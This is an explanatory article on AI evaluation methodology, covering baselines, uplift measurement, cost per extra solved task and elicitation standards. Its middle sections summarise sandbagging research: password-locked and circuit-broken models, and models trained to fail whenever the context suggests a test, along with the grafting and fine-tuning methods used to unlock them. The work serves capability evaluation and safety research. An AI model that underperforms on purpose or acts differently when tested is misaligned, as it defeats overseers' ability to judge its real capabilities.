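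The share is useful for combining tests with different scales. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build cheap programs to process large amounts of data, scores each task this way and averages the results. Its baseline is a set of uninformative answers, such as an empty string or a random label, and its ceiling is the score of the official answers graded against themselves. An agent that delivers nothing gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1.

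A perfect score is a safe upper limit, but it may be unreachable because some official answers may be wrong. Using 100% as the ceiling in the invented experiment lowers the three shares to 43%, 20% and 7%. The experts' 80% is reachable, but it isn't a safe upper limit because a model could beat it and push the share above 100%. It also depends on who the experts were, how long they had and whether they could run code. If they tried only 50 of the 200 tasks, their score would be an estimate with a 95% interval from about 69% to 91%, and the share of 33% could be anything from 24% to 53%.

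A small gap makes the share less certain, because any error in the uplift is divided by a small number. The 3-point lead over the vote could be between −2 and 8 points, so the share of 13% could be between about −10% and 36%. If the baseline were 78%, the gap would be four tasks, so each task would make up a quarter of it.

Measuring a gain as a share of the remaining gap can also reverse a conclusion. Python adds 15 points with reasoning off and 10 with reasoning on. As a share of the gap to an 80% ceiling, however, it helps slightly more with reasoning on (33% against 30%). With a 100% ceiling, it again helps slightly more with reasoning off (21% against 20%). Evaluators should therefore always report the underlying scores next to the share.

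### Abilities with a known ceiling

Researchers can avoid an uncertain ceiling by deliberately hiding an ability in a model. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. The score without the password is the baseline, and the score with it is the ceiling. Researchers can then measure how much of this known gap a technique closes without using the password.

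Training on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability on tasks with long answers, such as programming. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Reinforcement learning also worked in many cases, but not when the locked model almost never produced a right answer to reward.

*The Elicitation Game* compared more techniques and added models that were harder to unlock. Besides password-locked models, it used circuit-broken ones, whose training also pushes the model's internal activations away from their normal values whenever the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting and fine-tuning recovered the hidden ability, but steering, which adds a fixed direction to the activations, did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models. The paper recommended fine-tuning wherever evaluators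 have the access it requires.

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, challenged the result on steering. (Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test.) They too found the direction in which activations differ with and without the password. At five layers, they then set the activations' position along that direction to its usual value when the password is present, rather than adding a fixed amount. They call this grafting. The table gives results on school science questions for four of their eleven password-locked models.

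| Model | Gap (points) | Closed by grafting (%) | Closed by fine-tuning (%) | Closed by setting the position to zero (%) | Closed by random noise in the weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 80 | 98 | 102 | 34 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98 | 94 | 100 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 82 | 96 | 92 | 68 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 96 | 100 | 100 | 101 | 0 |

With gaps this wide, the share is a stable measure. A value slightly above 100% only means the model did a little better than it had with the password.

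Le and colleagues also explain why weaker steering fails. In one model they studied closely, accuracy stayed low until the position was about 60% of the way to its unlocked value, and then rose steeply. Steering that stops short of that point achieves almost nothing, even in a well-chosen direction. On the models released with *The Elicitation Game*, grafting closed 99% and 94% of the gap for two versions of Mistral-7B and 44% for Gemma-2-9B. The original verdict therefore partly reflected how the researchers had steered, much as a weak baseline can reflect a poor prompt.

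But grafting and fine-tuning require different information. Grafting needs a few examples of the model's activations in its honest state, which Le and colleagues mostly obtained with the password. An evaluator who has the password can use it directly instead of grafting. When Le and colleagues built the reference activations without the password, grafting closed only about 28% of the gap. Fine-tuning needs correct answers, which evaluators often have.

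The released circuit-broken model was harder to unlock. Grafting seemed to close 89% of the gap when the researchers read only the model's preferred answer letter, but the share fell to 35% when they let the model write freely, and its text was often incoherent. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026), the same group later restored the full ability of circuit-broken models by inserting stored activations from the password into the model's attention, which is close to supplying the password itself.

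Another group's results complicate the case for fine-tuning. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, tried several techniques on Mistral models with both locks. These are accuracies, in per cent:

| Technique | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
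|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Random noise in the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |

On the password-locked models, two simple prompts did far better than fine-tuning. In the paper's main experiments, fine-tuning used four demonstrations. If it also used four here, that would explain much of the disagreement, because Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. The table has no scores with the password, so readers can't calculate what share of the gap any technique closed.

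Even with a known ceiling, then, "fine-tuning works" and "steering fails" are claims about particular versions of those techniques.

### How far planted abilities resemble natural ones

Most models have no password and are under-elicited for mundane reasons, such as misreading a question. A planted lock may be easier to undo than these failures. Greenblatt and colleagues caution that their locked models learned a simple rule, whereas a natural failure may depend on the context in complicated ways. They had also trained the models to do the hidden task well, which probably left the ability easy to recover. When they trained small models with the lock from the beginning, unlocking took two to four times as much data as when they added the lock afterwards.

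The lock also covers only abilities that some prompt could bring out, so it couldn't have helped the team estimate how much Python, or any other tool or scaffold, would add.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), AISI and its partners had one group plant hidden abilities and another try to find them. Training on one correct demonstration of the test restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so a rise after training does not prove that a model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models that underperform because of their own goals may be harder to elicit than password-locked ones.

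How a behavior is planted also matters. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in 61 small models by seven training methods. They matched how often the models showed each quirk, then measured how easily four interpretability techniques could detect it. The results still varied widely. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers mixed them into the model's ordinary training, which is closer to how a natural quirk would arise. The study tested quirks rather than abilities, but a technique's score on one kind of planted lock could plausibly depend just as much on how researchers made the lock. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking that a planted model's text and activations look natural, and its survey of earlier work shows that few researchers had measured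 this.

Some newer locks are less artificial. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning, without a password, to train a model to fail whenever the context suggested a test, and grafting closed 99% of the gap. But when they trained the model to fail this way over a longer written answer, grafting failed in three of four attempts. Nobody has yet tested grafting on sandbagging that arose naturally.

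Closing 98% of a planted gap is therefore good evidence that a technique can work, but not that it will close as much of a natural gap. A technique that closes almost none of a planted gap, as random noise did here, has failed a test that is probably easy.

### METR's reference agents

Without a known ceiling, an evaluator can still learn a lot from having several reference points. METR did this in a 2024 study of how much post-training adds to an agent. It used 195 tasks, mostly in programming, computer administration and question answering. Three of its agents show the main steps:

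| Agent | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 before post-training, simple scaffold | 5 ± 2 |
| GPT-4 as released in June 2023, same scaffold | 30 ± 6 |
| The same release with METR's best scaffold | 38 ± 6 |

The best scaffold had more tools and better prompts. At each step it also generated eight possible actions and used a model trained on 8,947 human ratings to pick one. The final agent scored about 33 points higher than the raw model and 8 points higher than the released model, though the 8-point difference was not statistically significant. Reporting only the larger figure would credit METR's scaffold with improvements that OpenAI had already made.

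METR noted two flaws in its own baselines. It had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the 5% may be too low. It had also dropped some groups of tasks on which a trial agent never succeeded, which probably exaggerated the differences between agents.

METR also ran two public agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, with the same model. Both did noticeably worse than METR's simple scaffold. If METR had used AutoGPT as its only baseline, it could have reported a much larger uplift for the same final agent.

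Token limits don't explain the differences, because every agent had 500,000 tokens per task and scores had levelled off by then. The study didn't test the simple scaffold with an equivalent of the three-run vote, so it can't show whether repeated attempts would have gained the same 8 points. METR's tentative conclusion that it is hard to improve greatly on a model that has already had competent post-training also reflects the models available at the time. By 2026, AISI was finding that models still improved at 50 million tokens on hacking exercises.

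METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (February 2026) makes a similar comparison, testing whether two commercial coding agents beat METR's default scaffolds, one of which is now a ReAct agent. Across many random resamples of the data, Claude Code beat ReAct 50.7% of the time with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe, the other default, only 14.5% of the time with GPT-5. Neither difference was significant. ReAct was a weak reference in 2024 but hard to beat in 2026, so a scaffold's name is not enough to define a baseline, and authors need to publish the version they ran.

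### Extra cost and flattering choices

One objection to running all these baselines is their cost. In the invented experiment, comparing Python with the current setup costs $320 for 200 tasks. Doing nothing adds no cost, and the run with both reasoning and Python off adds $10. The vote adds $160, because the existing run of the current setup can serve as one of its three runs.

The team could instead spend the extra $170 on about 106 more tasks for the main comparison. That would narrow the 95% interval for the 10-point gain only slightly, from 4–16 to about 5–15, and the team would not learn that a vote gains 7 of those 10 points. Once the main comparison is reasonably clear, another baseline is usually worth more than another hundred tasks. Human experts are the exception, because having them attempt all 200 tasks could cost more than everything else combined.

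The more serious objection is that several baselines give authors several results to choose from. A developer can emphasize the 30-point result, while a critic can cite the 3-point one. Extra comparisons also raise the chance of a false positive. If a technique has no effect, testing it against three baselines at the 5% level gives up to about a 14% chance that at least one comparison looks significant.

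Publishing the whole table helps, but most readers will remember one number. The team can reduce the temptation by naming its main baseline before it runs anything. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a protocol for AI evaluations that would allow this. Evaluators decide how they will analyse the data, submit the plan to a repository that records the date, and explain any departures from it in the final report. The protocol doesn't specifically ask for a main baseline, but the analysis plan is the natural place to name one.

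Registration only works if it comes before the results. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, registered its plan and listed its deviations from it. It states that the registration predates the public posting of the manuscript, which is a weaker assurance than predating the data. AI evaluators need to be especially careful about this order because they can run a whole experiment in an afternoon and register the plan that evening. Registration also seems to be rare. *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a pitch for a registration format, reports that another project looked for preregistrations across 635 benchmarks and found none. Its writer has an interest in that finding, and experiments that use a benchmark can be registered even if the benchmark isn't.

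A team can still register a bad baseline. It could name the model with neither reasoning nor Python in its dated plan and report a gain of 30 points. The plan should therefore state the claim the team wants to test as well as the baseline. If the claim is that Python improves the current setup, the main baseline is that setup, and the gain is 10 points. If the claim is that Python is a better use of $1.20 than repeated attempts, the main baseline is the vote, and the gain is 3 points with an interval that includes zero.

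## How the baseline changes the decision to adopt a method

To choose a main baseline, the team has to know how it will use the result. The table matches four common questions with the comparisons that answer them.

| Question | Baseline | Answer in the invented experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Does Python cause a gain? | The same setup with only Python removed | Yes, about 10 points |
| Should Python become the default? | The current setup, and a simpler method at the same cost | It beats the current setup but may not beat the vote |
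| What is the most the model can do? | The best method anyone knows of | At least 60% |
| What could a misuser with little money or skill do? | Methods within that person's means | 50%, if the person can spend only $0.40 per task |

Combining Python with a vote might raise the 60% in the third row, but nobody has tried it.

To answer the last question, the evaluator has to specify the misuser's resources and skills. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of voluntary commitments for developers of general-purpose AI, shows how specific this can be. For its security rules, it defines one class of attacker as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals working for several months with up to €1 million for one operation. An evaluator could describe a weaker misuser in the same terms. If the 200 tasks were steps in a cyberattack, and the misuser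 could spend $0.40 per task and didn't know how to set up a sandbox, the best tested setup they could use would score 50%. A score of 60% would overstate what this person can do today, though perhaps not for long, since skilled people share their scaffolds.

Even the 50% doesn't measure how much the model helps this person, who might solve some of the tasks without it. Only a human uplift study can measure that. One example is DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that the company Scale AI built with a US government centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the developers wanted to study how much uplift a novice can get from a language model, and the best models answered about 67% of the 600 questions correctly. To measure uplift, someone would have to compare how novices do on the same questions with and without a model.

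### Cost per extra solved task

Someone choosing a default setup needs to know what the extra successes cost:

cost per extra solved task = (cost of new setup − cost of baseline) / (tasks solved by new setup − tasks solved by baseline)

On the 200 tasks, the setup with Python costs $240 and solves 120, while the current setup costs $80 and solves 100. Adding Python therefore costs $160 more and solves 20 more tasks, or $8 per extra task.

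Against a baseline of the model with neither Python nor reasoning, which costs $10 and solves 60 tasks, the cost per additional task drops to $230/60, or $3.83. That figure averages two additions with very different costs. Adding reasoning costs $70 and solves 40 more tasks, at $1.75 each. Adding Python then solves 20 more, at $8 each. The team already pays for reasoning, so it is deciding only whether to add Python at $8 per additional task.

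Python solves six more tasks than the majority vote at no extra cost, but the interval for this difference includes zero. The vote costs $160 more than the current setup and solves 14 more tasks, which is $11.43 per extra task.

Dividing total cost by total successes can also mislead. Python's $240 for 120 solved tasks averages $2 each. That looks worthwhile to a team that values a solved task at $5, but the last 20 tasks cost $8 each.

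The cost of $8 per extra task is also uncertain. It would be $5 if the uplift were 16 points, the top of the 95% interval, and $20 if the uplift were 4 points. If the interval for an uplift includes zero, the cost per extra task has no upper limit.

### When to adopt, reject or test further

Whether $8 is a good price depends on what a solved task is worth to the team. Call that value V. The net value of a setup, per task attempted, is then

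net value = V × success rate − cost per task

The table gives the net value in dollars of four setups, with the best in bold.

| Setup | V = $1 | V = $4 | V = $10 | V = $30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither Python nor reasoning | **0.25** | 1.15 | 2.95 | 8.95 |
| Current setup | 0.10 | **1.60** | 4.60 | 14.60 |
| Majority vote | −0.63 | 1.08 | 4.50 | 15.90 |
| Current setup with Python | −0.60 | 1.20 | **4.80** | **16.80** |

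If a solved task is worth $4, the weak baseline leads to the wrong decision. A team that sees only the $3.83 figure would adopt Python because it seems to be paying slightly less than a solved task is worth. But the team would lose 40 cents per task compared with not adopting it.

One setup, Python with reasoning off, is missing because the team never recorded its cost. It solves 45% of the tasks. If it costs less than $0.20 per task, it beats all four of the other setups when V is $4.

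These are best estimates, and a decision rule has to allow for error. The break-even uplift is the extra cost per task divided by V. The team can compare it with the 95% interval for the measured uplift:

- Adopt the technique if the whole interval is above the break-even uplift.
- Reject it if the whole interval is below.
- If the break-even uplift is inside the interval, test further, but only if the test costs less than the mistakes it is likely to prevent. Otherwise, go with the best estimate.

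The team should apply the rule to the current setup first, then to each rival it could actually use. Python costs $0.80 more per task than the current setup, and the interval for its uplift is 4 to 16 points. If V is $30, the break-even uplift is 2.7 points, which is below the interval, so Python is worth its cost. If V is $4, the break-even uplift is 20 points, which is above the interval, so the team should reject Python.

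If V is $10, the break-even uplift is 8 points, which is inside the interval. Suppose the team knows nothing else about the tool and treats the true uplift as normally distributed around 10 points with a standard deviation of 3.1. Then there is about a 26% chance that Python isn't worth its cost. Adopting it now rather than finding out the true uplift first loses about 5 cents per task on average, or about $480 over 10,000 future tasks. Running both setups on another 800 tasks would cost $1,280, so the team should adopt Python without more testing. With 100,000 future tasks, the expected loss is about $4,800. The same test would prevent about $3,800 of that on average, so it would be worth running.

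Python and the vote cost the same to run, so the break-even uplift is zero, which is also inside the interval. The best estimate is that Python solves 3 percentage points more tasks. At $30 per solved task, that is worth $0.90 per task attempted, or $9,000 over 10,000 tasks. If a secure sandbox would cost more than that to build and maintain, the vote is the better choice.

The rule lets each lost task cancel one gained task, which may be wrong. Python gained 30 tasks and lost 10. If V is $10, the 30 gains are worth $300 and the extra running cost is $160, so the team comes out ahead only if each loss costs it less than $14. A loss could easily cost more than that if customers rely on the task, though chance probably accounts for some of the 10 losses.

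Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that two systems with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. One may always fail the same tasks, so its users can learn to avoid them or do them by hand, while the other fails different tasks on each run. The Princeton researchers tested 14 models and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. A team that wants to run a setup without supervision should therefore repeat each task several times and compare the two conditions on consistency as well as success rate.

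### The argument for reporting only the highest score

Some people argue that risk assessors can ignore all these comparisons, because only the highest score matters to them. The argument can be put this way:

1. A model's danger depends on what anyone could get it to do.
2. Some of the people who will use the model may be better at elicitation than the evaluator.
3. If a model solves a task with one setup, it can do the task, however many other setups fail.
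4. Therefore the evaluator should report the best setup's score and ignore the differences between setups.

METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines support the argument most strongly. They recommend that an evaluator with several fine-tuned versions of a model, or several scaffolds, use the highest-performing one. METR gives three reasons for measuring a model with active elicitation and not only without it. First, someone may fine-tune or modify the model, for example after a theft or an open release. Second, even if nobody can do that, it is hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompts and tools might achieve, and a widely available model will have many users trying them. Third, the developer may have adjusted the model so that it fails the evaluation's particular tasks but keeps most of the underlying ability.

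Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can solve at least 55% of the 200 tasks. The current setup scores 50%, the vote 57% and Python 60%. The developer doesn't need to know whether Python really beats the vote, because both score above 55%. Reporting only the current setup's 50% would be a serious error.

The first three steps are sound, and they are a good reason to report the highest score. They don't justify ignoring baselines.

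Evaluators have limited budgets, so they must decide which techniques to try first, and the uplifts measured on earlier models are the best guide. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says it measures some models late and skips others because of limited capacity. METR's guidelines are also meant to save effort. The evaluator sorts a model's failures into three types. "Spurious" failures, such as a refusal or a truncated prompt, have an easy fix that would work on any set of tasks, so the evaluator may count those runs as successes. "Real" failures have no obvious fix, and they stand if a good-faith attempt to remove them doesn't work. "Tradeoffs" are failures whose fix might do harm elsewhere. For example, a model that checks every step too carefully may run out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could cause mistakes on other tasks. The evaluator can fix tradeoffs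 during the final test, or fix them beforehand and accept any that remain. The resulting score estimates what moderate effort would achieve, without requiring all of that effort.

Measuring a trend requires a constant method, which is another reason to keep a baseline. Suppose last year's model scored 40% on the 200 tasks with the current setup, and this year's model scores 50% with the current setup and 60% with Python. The newer model accounts for 10 points of the increase and Python for the other 10. Comparing only the highest scores would attribute all 20 points to the model. When METR changed its tasks, its estimate of how quickly models' task horizons have doubled since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports the old and new estimates side by side. Without the old estimates, readers might have mistaken some of that change for faster progress.

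The highest score can also be too high, because choosing the best of many setups exaggerates its score, as in a grid search. The risk grows if the evaluator picks the best result separately for each task. In the invented experiment, 130 of the 200 tasks were solved by the current setup, the Python setup or both, which gives 65%, more than either setup reaches alone. This figure includes some lucky runs, but it isn't meaningless, because an attacker who can recognise success could use both setups.

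In its guidelines, METR calls for held-out tasks to detect overfitting. If an agent scores much higher on the development tasks than on the held-out ones, it may be overfitted, and METR suggests testing an agent less closely fitted to the development tasks. Successes on very hard tasks may mean that a lucky guess is enough to pass. METR also recommends running the whole procedure on a well-known reference model, which serves as a kind of baseline, to check that the score is plausible.

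Risk assessors need at least two results: the best setup's score on held-out tasks, to compare with a danger threshold, and a fixed, simpler setup's score, to track how models change over time.

### Wrongly rejecting and wrongly adopting

For a business, the two possible mistakes often cost similar amounts. If V is $10 and the team makes Python its default when the true uplift is only 4 points, it loses 40 cents per task. If it rejects Python when the true uplift is 16 points, it misses out on 80 cents per task. It can reverse either decision the next month.

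A risk assessor who wrongly rejects a technique may report that a dangerous model is safe. This mistake is worst before a developer releases a model's weights publicly, because the developer can't withdraw the copies if a user later finds that the technique works. Keeping a useless technique mainly wastes computing time. If the technique lowers the score, the assessor will see that and use the result from the simpler setup.

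Let p be the probability that a technique helps. Including it is worthwhile if

p > cost of wrongly including it / (cost of wrongly including it + cost of wrongly leaving it out)

If leaving out a useful technique is nine times as bad as including a useless one, a risk assessor should include any technique with more than a 10% chance of helping. By that standard, the assessor should certainly run Python and the vote each on its own, and probably the two combined, even though the evidence that Python beats the vote is weak.

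A false alarm from an inflated score could also delay a useful model or lead a developer to spend its safety budget on the wrong risk. Assessors should therefore apply the low bar only when choosing which techniques to try. The final score must still come from held-out tasks and be checked for cheating and lucky guesses.

METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that their safety margin is large enough to cover future improvements. Ideally, another team then tries to beat the score. If that team succeeds easily, the first evaluators rejected or overlooked something that mattered.

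### What rules and standards ask for

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to a legal requirement. Developers don't have to sign it and can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but the European Commission can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code's definition of elicitation refers to the full range of capabilities that people can likely attain.

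The main provision is in Appendix 3.2. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises it as a duty to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and minimise under-elicitation. Elicitation must also match the capabilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use. These requirements correspond to different baselines. The Code defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice, which suggests the best known method. Matching a misuser may mean a much weaker method, and matching expected use may mean an ordinary scaffold with default settings. The same model could score 60% under one requirement and 50% under another, so the developer should report a separate result for each.

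The Code also requires evaluations to have internal validity, meaning accurate results without methodological flaws that could undermine them. Its examples of how to show this include controlling for confounding variables and rerunning an evaluation while varying individual parts. A removal baseline does both, but these are only examples.

The relevant US document, NIST AI 800-2, is voluntary and apparently still a draft. NIST took comments on it until 31 March 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science was still linking to the draft in July, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. According to the Princeton researchers, the draft's principles for designing an evaluation are comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimisation, which is its term for elicitation. These can conflict, because optimising the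 setup for each model makes scores less comparable and costs more. The draft also says that high-stakes risk assessments may focus on a model's best or worst behaviour. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) adds that the draft advises evaluators to document how they will use the results and not to generalise them beyond their intended scope. An evaluator who follows this advice has already made many of the decisions involved in choosing a baseline.

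A newer NIST draft deals with the effect of AI on people. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened it for comment on 24 November, with a deadline of 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.)

The most specific requirements come from a reporting standard, STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed in consultation with 23 experts. It covers what developers publish about tests of chemical and biological abilities. Among other things, a report should give:

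- the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing and the elicitation techniques, in sufficient detail
- representative scores, such as the mean and the maximum, with their uncertainty and the number of runs
- results from ablations (tests with a component removed) or other alternative conditions
- human performance on the same test, or another comparison point if a human baseline isn't feasible
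- what results would rule a dangerous ability in or out

Reporting both the mean and the maximum shows readers typical performance as well as the highest score. The item on ablations comes close to calling for a removal baseline, but the checklist leaves the choice of condition to the developer. In the invented experiment, both the model with neither Python nor reasoning and the vote would qualify as alternative conditions. McCaslin and colleagues also say that STREAM assesses the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the evaluation. A developer can therefore choose a flattering baseline and still meet the standard in full, although an informed reader would be able to tell.

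### Testing again on new models

A decision to adopt a method can go out of date when the model changes. In a February 2026 comparison, METR found that the commercial agents Claude Code and Codex did not significantly outperform its own scaffolds, but the best of those scaffolds differed even between two models of the time. In preliminary measurements, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts and then sees the result. GPT-5 did better with Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step and has copies of the model rate them. An evaluator who chose a scaffold by testing only one of these models would have picked the worse scaffold for the other.

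METR checked several other explanations for the commercial agents' failure to win. The scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored those runs. Claude Code's results were still rising at the original limit of 8 million tokens, but raising the limit to 32 million barely changed the estimate. It seems more plausible that the agents failed to win because companies build them for programmers who check in regularly, whereas METR's tasks involve no human. For example, GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply.

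These results may not apply to later models. In a forum discussion, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, one participant writes that GPT models, including GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, are generally believed to do better in Codex than elsewhere. Another replies that METR found no significant difference. Both could be right, because METR's February comparison used GPT-5. A company may train its newer models to work well with its own scaffold, and METR thought it plausible that GPT-5-Codex, a version specialised for coding, would make better use of Codex. A forum comment is weak evidence that this has happened, but it is reason enough to run the comparison again. METR expects to keep repeating it as new models come out.

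Adopting a technique also changes the current-practice baseline. Once the team uses Python by default, that baseline includes Python, and the team has to decide whether to keep the tool for each new model. Suppose the next model solves 70% of the tasks without Python and 72% with it, at the same prices. Each extra solved task would then cost $40 instead of $8. If a solved task is worth $10, the team would lose an average of 60 cents on every task it ran with Python.

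A team that tests the new model only in its existing setup would see the score rise from 60% to 72% and have no reason to suspect the tool. Running the 200 tasks without Python as well would cost $80 and, at that rate of loss, pay for itself after about 130 tasks. A large price change or a major scaffold update is also a good reason to repeat the comparison, since either can change the cost per extra solved task even if the model stays the same.
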